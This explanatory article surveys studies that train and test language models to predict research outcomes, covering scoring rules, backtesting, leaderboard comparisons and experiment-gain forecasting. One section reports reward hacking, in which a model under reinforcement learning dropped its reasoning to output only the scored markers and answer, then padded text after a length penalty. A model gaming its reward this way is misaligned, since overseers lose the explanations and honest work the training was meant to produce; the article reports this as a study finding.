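# Training Research Taste by Predicting Outcomes: How Far Late-Arriving Results Can Teach Research Judgment

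## Research taste and why its feedback comes late

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. Alignment Forum's *Research Taste*, a short entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers toward productive lines of inquiry. Several groups have recently tried to measure this ability in language models, and some have tried to train it. Most of them ask a model to predict the outcome of a piece of research and then compare the prediction with the result.

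*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. For example, a researcher might study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. She chooses a problem when she decides that jailbreaks deserve her next six months. She designs an experiment when she looks for a comparison that would separate two explanations of why a jailbreak works and use as few resources as possible. She interprets a result when she decides whether a three-point improvement is real or the kind of difference another random seed would produce.

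A researcher can have one of these skills without the others, and may run excellent experiments on a question that nobody needs answered. Feedback on the skills also arrives at very different speeds. A rerun can expose a bad interpretation by the next morning, and the flaws in a badly designed experiment usually show up within days or weeks. But it may not be clear whether a problem deserved six months of work until long after the six months are over.

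### Few examples, and slow ones

Researchers learn most of their taste much as a neural network learns, though it can look like a gift. A network starts with poor guesses and improves by seeing many varied examples with the right answers. Researchers see far fewer examples because feedback on whether an idea was good can take months. Someone who finishes a project every quarter gets only four results a year, and each is an unclear measure of the idea because it also depends on luck and execution. Under these conditions, researchers' confidence in their judgment tends to grow faster than its accuracy.

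A student can get feedback sooner by guessing what a mentor will advise before asking, or by reading a paper's method section and writing down the expected result before reading on. Both give more examples per month, though mentors make mistakes and published papers over-represent what worked. Writing the guess down matters because a vague expectation is easy to revise in hindsight.

The proposal is to train language models in the same habit on a larger scale. The model reads a description of an experiment with the result removed, then predicts a winner, a number or a probability. Once the result arrives or someone looks it up, a fixed rule scores the prediction by how close it came, and training adjusts the model so that later predictions score better. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 6,000 pairs of competing research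 ideas for training, each labelled with the idea that did better, which is more outcomes than any researcher sees in a career.

Prediction is also useful before any training. AI research agents now propose more experiments than anyone has the compute to run, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, so even a rough forecast helps decide which ones to run. The related work listed in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) includes studies that asked models to predict which of two ideas will score higher, how a neuroscience or social-science study will come out, what score a method will reach, and what a research community will study next.

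### Why not simply ask experts?

Training on expert ratings of ideas is an alternative to training on outcomes, but experts disagree, and their ratings only weakly predict what happens when somebody tries an idea. Ratings are, however, available in hours rather than months, and they can cover questions that no experiment settles.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals. When the researchers judged alone, one person's preference between two proposals matched a held-out colleague's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% once pairs of researchers had discussed their differences and the analysis kept only strongly confident judgments, though that figure rests on 65 comparisons. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites a similar figure, 56.1% agreement between reviewers, from an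 earlier study of research ideas in natural language processing.

Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% to one researcher misreading the text. Outcomes could in principle settle the disputes about facts, but they would help much less with the disputes about importance, and a model that learns only from outcomes will not learn a view on those.

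Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) give the more direct evidence against ratings in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written either by a human expert or by a language model. Reviewers had scored all the ideas beforehand, and other reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the model's ideas fell from 6.0 before execution to 4.1 after, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. Scores before and after execution correlated weakly in most cases.

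With 43 projects and each idea counted once, the human ideas scored higher after execution, but not by a statistically significant margin. The scores of the model's ideas did fall significantly more than those of the human ideas. The later scores are still human ratings, but the reviewers could see experimental results and code. A model trained only on the earlier scores would have learned to prefer the ideas whose scores later fell more.

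### Four kinds of outcome

How late the feedback comes depends on the prediction. The delays below are rough, and those in the last two rows vary widely between fields.

| Outcome | Typical delay | What a prediction might state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run | Hours to days | How much a change to the training recipe improves the model |
| A benchmark comparison in a paper | Months | Which of two methods wins on more benchmarks |
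| A replication | Months to years | Whether a second team finds the same effect |
| Influence on a field | Years | Whether other researchers build on the work |

Training runs can take hours or days. In Wang and colleagues' records, 2,653 experiments used 171,862 hours on H100s (Nvidia processors common in AI data centers), an average of about 65 processor-hours each. A machine with eight H100s would finish an average experiment in about eight hours. Experiments on speeding up inference (running a finished model) averaged 16 processor-hours, while those that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding averaged about 400, or about two days on the same machine.

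A comparison fit for a paper takes longer because people have to build it. Si and colleagues gave participants three months per idea, and the participants worked 103 hours on average to produce the code and a four-page paper before reviewing began. A replication can start only when the original study is out, and a second team must then find the money and a reason to repeat it. There is no single moment when influence can be measured, so researchers who want a number for it use a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for success such as a citation count.

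The quick outcomes mostly test whether someone understands how a particular system will respond to a particular change. This skill is closer to experimental design than to problem choice, which depends mainly on the slow outcomes at the bottom of the table. So the part of taste with the most training data is probably not the part researchers most admire in each other.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual measure for probabilistic predictions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of a forecaster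 without skill.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what she states, and the term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. She therefore gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability she believes. *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, includes this short proof (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). With q = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.8 gives 0.22, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

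Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome would instead reward exaggeration. At q = 0.7, the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest when the forecaster states p = 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it makes honesty optimal. Such a rule can also serve as a training signal because, as *AlphaBet* (2026) notes, it needs only the stated forecast and the eventual outcome. Nobody has to observe the true probability, which is impossible for a single experiment.

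One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A person who claims certainty about events that happen 70% of the time still gets a perfect score on seven questions out of ten. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over prediction-market prices. An advantage half that size takes roughly four times as many. A researcher who sees four outcomes a year would need about 87 years to collect 350. The figure of 350 applies only loosely to research, though, because market prices are a demanding baseline and research projects are not market questions.

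Many studies instead ask the predictor to choose between two options. They report pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the predictor picks the option that turned out better. A language model's answer can depend on which option comes first. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Wen and colleagues guard against this by asking each question in both orders and counting the answer as correct only if the model picks the right idea both times.

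This order-consistent scoring moves the chance level, which is easy to miss when reading results:

- A model that flips an independent coin for each order is right both times in 25% of pairs.
- A model with an arbitrary but stable preference, say for the idea whose name comes first in the alphabet, gives the same answer in both orders and is right in 50% of pairs.
- A model that always picks whichever idea it reads first contradicts itself on every pair and earns nothing.

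A model that cannot predict outcomes but gives the same answer in both orders on a share c of the pairs will score about c/2. An accuracy of 40% can therefore come from some predictive ability and many inconsistent answers, or from no predictive ability and consistent answers on about 80% of the pairs. Such figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that average over the two orders, as Baig and colleagues do, because guessing scores 50% in those studies.

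### Looking up the answer instead of waiting

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. In backtesting, the experimenter asks the model to predict events that happened after that date. The experimenter can then look up the outcomes immediately instead of waiting months or years for them.

Wen and colleagues worked this way with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose cutoff they give as June 1, 2024. Every pair in their test set contains at least one idea published after that day, and when they let the model search the literature, they restricted it to earlier papers. The method depends on such precautions because if the answer reaches the model early (leakage), the model can recall the result instead of predicting it. The test questions also become outdated, since a newer model with a later cutoff may have been trained on the papers they are based on.

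A model can be trained on past outcomes in two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples paired with correct answers. In the simplest version Wen and colleagues tried, each example was a research goal with two ideas, and the correct answer was the idea that had performed better.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts, an objective check determines the reward for each, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics, the check might compare a final answer with the known solution. In forecasting, it is a scoring rule applied once the outcome is known. The model can reason at length before it answers, and nobody has to supply examples of good reasoning.

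*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a controlled trial of the second method on news questions whose answers were already known. Only the scoring rule varied, while the model, data and number of training steps stayed fixed. All five rules were proper, so in theory each rewards the same honest forecast, but the trained models differed. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on a logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error, meaning that stated probabilities came closest to observed frequencies. The choice of rule therefore matters for training taste, at least when training is finite.

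### The stake for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. If AI systems improve quickly, human researchers may not keep up with the risks, and one response is to hand more of the safety work to the AI systems themselves. Much of that work involves hard-to-verify tasks, whose output nobody can score reliably soon after it is produced. Judging a research proposal is one such task, and a poor choice can waste months.

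Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about these tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could produce safety assessments that look compelling but are badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work, because human judgment of such tasks has systematic flaws. The essay *Alignment is not solved* accepts that taste might become a bottleneck, but suggests that developers could probably create training data for it, or let models try many things and filter the findings afterwards.

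Outcome prediction could be one source of such data if its feedback arrives soon enough to train on and if a skill learned on questions with known results carries over to questions without them. For the hardest questions without known results, Anthropic, the AI company behind TASTE, sees no alternative to using human judgment as the ground truth, though it concedes that humans often disagree about what the ground truth should be.

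## Predicting which published method performs better

Results tables in AI papers record how different methods performed, so comparing those methods takes no new experiments. Wen and colleagues (2025) turned such tables into questions for a language model about which method did better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) did the same with leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. In both studies, a model trained on thousands of labelled pairs of methods picked the better one about three times in four. It is less clear how much of this accuracy reflects research judgment, because a model can also do well by working out which method is newer.

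### From results tables to test questions

Wen and colleagues collected papers from ten conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, extracted the benchmarks, methods and scores from each paper. It also summarized each method, with instructions to leave out all results.

Papers often describe their baselines, the existing methods they compare their own against, briefly and sometimes unfairly. The team therefore had the model summarize each baseline from the paper that introduced it, and discarded baselines whose original paper they could not find. As a result, each summary in a pair is based on a description by the method's own authors.

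The team paired methods only within a single paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. For example, LoRA and prompt tuning both adapt a model by training a small number of extra parameters, and comparing them across papers would be unfair if one paper's experiments trained many more of these parameters. The team labeled the method that won on more benchmarks as better, and dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Counting wins makes the label less sensitive to one odd result, but it ignores margins, so a method that narrowly wins two benchmarks and badly loses a third still counts as better.

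The 6,000 training pairs date from before GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff and the 1,585 test pairs from after it, so the test resembles what a researcher does when judging something new with knowledge of the field's past. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and by the fourth round they found wrong labels in only 2.5% of the sample.

The literature search helped only when the model read more than abstracts. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no search and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. With abstracts alone, it scored 38.8%, because the abstracts biased it toward older methods.

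### Labels worked and self-written reasoning did not

On the full test set, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels alone, it scored 77.0%.

Wen and colleagues also tried to train the model to reason before answering. No good written reasoning exists for these questions, so they had GPT-4.1 write several lines of reasoning for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model on one of the rest. Accuracy was 48.0% when they picked the reasoning at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it, so using a language model to pick did not help.

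They attribute this to the poor reasoning of a model near chance, which the filter cannot remove. For example, if the model reasoned soundly on a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right on 60% of all pairs, and two thirds of the reasoning that passed the filter would still be guesswork. The same method works better in mathematics, where a guess rarely gives the right number.

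Fine-tuning helped a weaker model much less. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model with a September 2021 knowledge cutoff, rose from 45.0% to 53.7% on the same data. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it is stronger at reasoning and was trained on more recent research.

The paper also describes untuned models as no better than random guessing, but order-consistent scoring makes this hard to establish. If a model scores 51.4% and changes its answer with the order of the options on, say, a fifth of the pairs, it is right on 64% of the others. Each pair where it changes its answer gives one right and one wrong answer, so its average over the two orders would be about 61%. The paper does not report how often GPT-4.1 changes its answer this way, so part of the rise to 77% may come from the model learning to ignore the order of the options.

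### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

To compare the model with human experts, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics such as alignment and long-context models. Each group judged 6 to 12 pairs from the test set, 45 in all, and each judgment took nine minutes on average. Each group's majority vote counted as its answer, and these votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while the tuned model with its literature search was right on 29 (64.4%).

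A sample of 45 pairs is small for a claim that the model beats experts. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), or √(0.644 × 0.356/45) ≈ 0.071 for the model. The 95% intervals are therefore about 50% to 78% for the model and 34% to 64% for the experts.

Both sides judged the same pairs, so the difference between them could be statistically significant even though their intervals overlap. The test depends on the pairs that exactly one side got right, where the model leads by seven. The paper does not report how many of these pairs there were. If there were nine, split eight to one, a lead of seven or more in either direction would arise by chance only 4% of the time. If the two sides' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 23, and such a lead would arise by chance about one time in five.

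The scoring also favored the experts. They answered each pair once, while the model got credit only if it answered correctly in both orders. If its answer changed with the order on a tenth of the pairs, averaging over the two orders would raise its score by five points. The model's true lead may therefore be larger than reported, though it remains uncertain.

The individual experts matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement of reviewers on conference papers. But five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, so the experts seem to have had little information in common about the outcome. When the team kept only the best expert on each topic, accuracy rose to 60.0%. That figure overstates the experts' accuracy because the team chose them by their scores on the same pairs. These results suggest that the pairs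 are hard for people who work in the field and that the model is probably no worse than they are.

### A smaller model trained on leaderboards

Mule and colleagues took their outcomes from PapersWithCode, a now-closed website that collected published scores into leaderboards. They started with 1,918 leaderboards, mostly in language processing, and had a language model summarize each method without giving its name, year or results. The task is to predict which of two methods scores higher on a single benchmark, which is narrower than predicting the winner of a vote over several benchmarks.

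The narrower question matters because the answer can change with the benchmark. For example, the Efficient Audio Transformer leads one audio-classification leaderboard but ranks much lower on another, and the trained model predicted both results. But leaderboard entries come from different papers, so they can differ in model size or training data as well as in the idea. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only methods from the same paper.

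To compare gaps across leaderboards, Mule and colleagues rescaled every metric so that the worst entry scores 0 and the best scores 1, and averaged the metrics if a leaderboard had several. They then divided the difference between two methods' scores by the standard deviation of all scores on that leaderboard. They classified pairs about one standard deviation apart (0.8 to 1.2) as hard, those about two apart as medium and those about three apart as easy. They left out all other pairs, including near ties. This gave 11,488 pairs, with 869 in the test set.

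The simplest training used only labels. With g for the research goal, h_A and h_B for the two methods and y for the correct label, the quantity that training reduces is

L = −log P(y | g, h_A, h_B).

The loss is a logarithmic scoring rule, so the probability the model assigns to a label can serve as a forecast. The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the winner a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so it penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. Averaged over both orders of the two methods, the Brier score improved from 0.251, about the same as always forecasting 0.5, to 0.168.

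The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to train on modest hardware. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Showing GPT-5 three solved examples did not help.

Mule and colleagues report how often each model gave the same answer in both orders, so here we can separate consistency from skill. The last column counts each order separately.

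| Model | Consistent answers | Right when consistent | Order-consistent accuracy | Average over both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 29% | 69% | 20.1% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 94% | 82% | 77.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 89% | 69% | 61.1% | 67% |

The untrained model mostly chose by position, and much of the apparent 57-point gain came from training it out of doing so. Averaged over both orders, the score still rose by 24 points, a large improvement. Averaging reduces the trained model's lead over GPT-5 by less, from 16 points to 13.

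The trained model was right on 71% of the hard pairs and about 85% of the medium and easy ones, as one would expect if bigger gaps are easier to predict. GPT-5's accuracy instead fell from 62% on the hard pairs to 61% on the medium ones and 56% on the easy ones, although there were only 91 easy pairs.

Newer general models may also need less training for such questions. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untried changes to AI systems by how much they would help, without giving it any past results to learn from. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains, where guessing would give 0. The task is too different for this result to replicate or overturn either study.

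### Training the reasoning as well

Because a label alone gives a researcher no reason to believe it, Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to explain its choice before making it. Each output earned 3 points if the choice was right and lost 3 if it was wrong. It could gain or lose up to one more point for formatting, depending on whether it had markers around the reasoning and a clearly labelled answer.

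For each pair, the model wrote four outputs, and training compared each output's reward with the group's average. If all four have the correct format and three choose the right method, their rewards are 4, 4, 4 and −2, which average 2.5. Dr. GRPO, the simpler of the two training algorithms, makes the three right outputs more likely because their rewards are 1.5 above average, and makes the wrong one less likely because its reward is 4.5 below. The other algorithm, DAPO, also scales these differences by the spread of rewards within the group.

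Starting this process from the untrained model led to reward hacking. After about 23,000 steps, the outputs grew very long and the reward fell sharply. Then the outputs shrank to nine tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the reward recovered. The model had stopped reasoning and wrote only the required markers and an answer. This didn't lower the reward, because the reward didn't depend on the text between the markers. When the team added a penalty for outputs under 600 characters and kept the model closer to its starting point, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering.

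The hacked model still scored 72.7%. It had learned to predict, but it did not provide the explanation the exercise was meant to produce.

The team fixed this by first fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning. For 170 training pairs, they found a paper that reported both methods and explained why one did better, and they used those explanations as the examples. Fine-tuning alone brought accuracy only to 37.5%, but it gave reinforcement learning some real reasoning to build on. Training with DAPO then raised accuracy to 71.35%, and the model kept writing coherent explanations.

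The model reached the same accuracy when trained with Dr. GRPO, but its explanations got shorter during training and were often reduced to the claim that one idea was "more recent", although the summaries contained no dates. Starting from longer explanations written by GPT-5 did not work better. Accuracy was 25.5% after fine-tuning on 1,369 of them, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.9%.

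Mule and colleagues then tested the models on two other test sets. One has 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with results published in 2024 or later. The other comes from Wen and colleagues, who supplied 1,750 pairs, more than the 1,585 in their paper. All figures are order-consistent accuracies in percent.

| Model | Leaderboard test set | Other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
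| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained on labels only | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Reinforcement only (DAPO) | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Reasoning examples, then DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61.1 | 46.0 | not reported |

The model's score of 49.1% in other fields is somewhat better than guessing. It chose the same method in both orders on about 80% of these pairs, so guessing would score about 40%. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is about 59%, which is well below its accuracy in the field it was trained on and a few points above GPT-5's.

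Training on labels does best on the leaderboard test set, and reinforcement learning tends to do better elsewhere. The reasoning does not seem to explain this advantage. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, shown in the last column, the two best models were one that stopped reasoning altogether and one whose reasoning shrank to superficial remarks. The model with coherent explanations did worse there than the one trained on labels alone. So reinforcement learning may help a model apply its skill to new questions, but these results do not show that explaining the choice helps.

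Mule and colleagues compare their 67.5% with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is the tougher comparison, since it scored 77% on nearly the same questions.

### Is the model just spotting the newer method?

Authors seldom publish a new method that loses to its baselines, so when both methods in a pair come from one paper, the paper's own method usually wins. A model that learned to recognize that method could score well without judging either idea. Even with the authors' praise removed, the model could identify the newer method from a summary that describes a fix for a known weakness of an older technique or mentions recent components.

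Wen and colleagues do not report how often the paper's own method won, so the accuracy of this shortcut on their test set is unknown. A similar figure can be calculated for the leaderboard pairs from the published counts. The later method won 55% of the test pairs and the earlier one 21%, and in the remaining 23% both came from the same year. Always choosing the later method, and guessing when the years match, would be right on about 67% of the pairs, which is better than GPT-5. On the easy pairs the same rule scores 84%, almost exactly the same as the trained model.

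Both teams tested for shortcuts. The best evidence from Wen and colleagues is that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older method had won. A model that always chose the newer method would be wrong whenever the older one had won. They also found that adding the names of famous laboratories to the summaries of losing methods made little difference, and that the model slightly preferred longer summaries. These two results are reassuring about other biases but provide little evidence about whether the model favors the paper's own method, since neither length nor a laboratory's name identifies that method.

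They then used a language model to search for shortcuts automatically. From small samples of ideas that the predictor had preferred and rejected, the model proposed 500 ways in which the two groups might differ, such as heavier mathematics. Averaged over the 289 features they kept, the predictor's accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% on pairs where the loser did. The predictor thus uses such features somewhat but does not depend on them.

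The way the team chose those 289 features makes the test a weaker answer to this objection. They kept a feature only if the winner had more of it in 25% to 75% of the pairs, presumably so that both groups were large enough to compare. But if the paper's own method wins more than three quarters of the time, a feature that identified it perfectly would fall outside that range and be dropped. Some of the remaining features also support the objection. The predictor scored 81.6% on pairs where the winner had more of a "novel conceptual framework" and 61.2% where the loser did.

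Mule and colleagues' model trained on labels was more accurate when the newer method had won (84.9% of pairs) than when the older one had (69.7%). Length did not significantly affect this model, although two of the models trained by reinforcement favored longer summaries by about 12 points. Rewording the winning idea changed no model's accuracy significantly, so the models do not seem to rely on phrasing.

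They argue that recency is a real regularity, since newer methods do tend to score higher. That is a fair defense of the model as a predictor of leaderboards, but it helps less with choosing between two ideas that colleagues proposed this week, because both are new. The 202 test pairs from the same year match that choice most closely, and on these the model trained on labels scored 65.4%. Consistent guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is about seven points, or a little more because many pairs share a method. Some skill therefore remains without recency, but much less than 77% suggests. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored between 53.5% and 64.9% on these pairs.

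Even that figure may overstate how well the model forecasts, because the study's main split is not by date. The team put each method in either the training set or the test set, but both sets include methods from the same years. The model could therefore learn from other entries what was winning on a leaderboard in a given year, including entries published after the method it had to judge. A forecaster at the time would not have had this information. Qwen3's knowledge cutoff is also undocumented.

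The stricter check used 52 pairs drawn only from 2025 papers. The best trained model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, a difference too small to draw conclusions from.

The results on the pairs from Wen and colleagues are the closest thing to an outside check on either study. They show that something learned from leaderboards carries over to comparisons within a paper. But a preference for newer methods would also carry over, and it would help there for the reason the objection gives.

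Wen and colleagues also argue that GPT-3.5-turbo would have improved more if the data contained an easy shortcut. This rules out crude cues such as wording, but not cues that take knowledge of the field to notice, such as which method is newer. GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge ends in 2021, so it would struggle to tell which of two methods from 2023 came first. Wen and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features.

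A more direct test would use only pairs in which both methods are baselines, or only pairs in which the paper's own method lost. Neither study reports such a test. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related test for medicine, which, unlike AI research, has trial registries that record failures as well as successes. The test would check whether language models predict worse in fields where the published record looks more favorable than the registry.

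Judging a published method also differs from judging a proposal. Jaffe and Sherburn object that most tests of research judgment are retrospective, and many rank completed papers. A summary drawn from a finished paper describes the version of the idea that remained after months of debugging, which its proposer could not have described at the start.

Wen and colleagues came closest to a prospective test with 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half written by a language model and the rest by experts. Researchers had already tested the ideas, and the summaries again came from the write-ups. For each idea, the model predicted whether the idea or its baseline performed better. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would score at least that well about 8% of the time.

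What the 63.6% accuracy shows depends on how often the new ideas won, which the paper does not report. If they won about half the time, it is weak evidence of judgment. If they won only a third of the time, always choosing the baseline would have done slightly better than the model, while always choosing the new idea would have been right only a third of the time. The result would then be evidence that the model does not simply favor new ideas, but it would not show much skill.

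## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments before they run

A research group's own experiment logs give a model less chance to score well just by spotting the newer method. Every logged change was new when someone tried it, and the logs include the changes that made things worse. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that many proposed ideas do not improve the score. Results from these experiments also arrive within hours or days.

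Predicting how much a change will raise or lower a score is harder than choosing between two methods. The predictor receives a description of the experimental environment, including the model, the data, the compute budget and the scoring test. It also receives one proposed change, often as edited code, and sometimes the results of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues call a language model in this role a research world model, after the models that game-playing programs use to anticipate the effects of a move.

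### Stating a gain

The gain is the score with the change minus the score of an unchanged reference, with the sign flipped when lower scores are better, so a positive gain is always an improvement. In pretraining, where a model first learns from large amounts of text, Wang and colleagues measure bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of a test text. Lower is better, so a change that takes it from 1.200 to 1.185 has a gain of 0.015.

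Two runs of the same change rarely give the same gain, so the prompt must specify which value to predict. Wang and colleagues ask for the median, the value that half of all repeated runs would exceed. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a very similar prompt, with an instruction not to give a best case or a confidence score instead.

Wang and colleagues score answers by their average distance from the measured gains, so the best forecast is the median, which has the smallest expected distance from an uncertain number. This scoring rule rewards exaggerated forecasts on yes-or-no questions, but the median is a sensible target for a gain. It can still hide the risk of a bad result. A change that helps by 0.01 in three runs out of five and ruins training in the other two has a median gain of 0.01.

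### Spearman correlation

Someone deciding which experiments to run mostly needs their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five changes:

| Change | Measured gain | Predicted gain | Measured rank | Predicted rank | Squared rank difference |
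| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.030 | +0.012 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | +0.018 | +0.020 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | +0.005 | +0.004 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | −0.002 | −0.015 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −0.040 | −0.006 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n items, no ties and squared rank differences that add up to D, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)).

Here D is 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the predictor had also swapped A and C, putting C first, B second and A third, D would be 10 and the correlation 0.5. The measure ignores the size of each effect. The predictor expected change E to do slight damage when it did a lot, but only the swapped ranks lowered the correlation.

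### Past results in the prompt

Wang and colleagues ran 2,653 experiments across nine environments. Six involve pretraining small language models, including one diffusion model, which fills in text over several passes. The other three involve training a model in mathematics, training one in coding, and speeding up a finished model. Because the team ran the experiments itself, the predictor, Claude Opus 5, had probably not seen the results in training.

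In five environments, the team held back some of the changes and asked Opus 5 to predict their gains, once without any past results and once with the results of other changes from the same environment in the prompt. Two statistical methods also made predictions from the same past results. The nearest-neighbor method finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain, and ridge regression fits a linear formula that predicts the gain from a change's features. The last three columns give the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains.

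| Environment | Past results | Opus 5 alone | Better statistical method | Opus 5 with past results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, 100M parameters | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Training in mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Training in coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Inference speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

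The past results raised the mean correlation from 0.506 to 0.774, roughly the step from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example above. The average error in the predicted sizes also fell, by 30% to 90%. The error fell most for inference speed, from 13.2 to 1.3 tokens per second, while the errors of both statistical methods stayed near 13. In that environment, a setting that damages the model's output too much counts as zero speed, so the past results may have helped Opus 5 predict which settings would fail the quality check.

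Without past results, Opus 5 had to rely on its general knowledge of machine learning. That knowledge was of some use, but Opus 5 did no better in any of the five environments than ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to a few hundred local results.

Opus 5 learned from the past results only by reading them in its prompt, without any training of its weights. It would lose what it had learned if a new prompt left those results out.

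### Results from other environments

A group starting on a new system has no past results for it. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues took five of the pretraining environments in turn and gave Opus 5 only results from the other four, 244 in all. Opus 5 had to predict the results of 71 changes in the fifth, and the team removed those changes and close variants from the prompt.

The rank correlation rose in all five environments, from 0.628 to 0.729 on average. This improvement is less certain than the one from local results, because the 95% intervals for the improvement include zero in two environments. The predicted sizes hardly improved. Their error fell by about 7% on average and rose in one environment. So the model seems to learn more from results elsewhere about which changes are better than about how much better they are.

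Nearest neighbor averaged 0.36 here and ridge regression 0.25, both far below what Opus 5 scored without seeing any past results. For example, one proposed change to Nanochat, a small open-source language model, was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so nearest neighbor predicted a gain of 0.018. But Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, and the measured result was a loss of 0.036.

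Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035 and got this case right without seeing any past results. The case is therefore good evidence for the value of reading the environment's description, something similarity matching does not do, but not for the value of past results.

The five "environments" are also more alike than they might seem. All are conventional language models with 100 to 190 million parameters, and the team scored them on the same ten groups of test questions. Nobody has shown that pretraining results help predict results in other areas, such as reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to pretraining.

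### Would a better model do instead?

In the 100-million-parameter environment, Wang and colleagues compared giving the model past results with two other ways to improve its predictions. The first was having the model reason more. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the rank correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding past results at the lowest setting raised it to 0.892.

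The correlation also varied by model. Across 13 language models, it ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without past results and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them, so every model given past results did better than any model without them.

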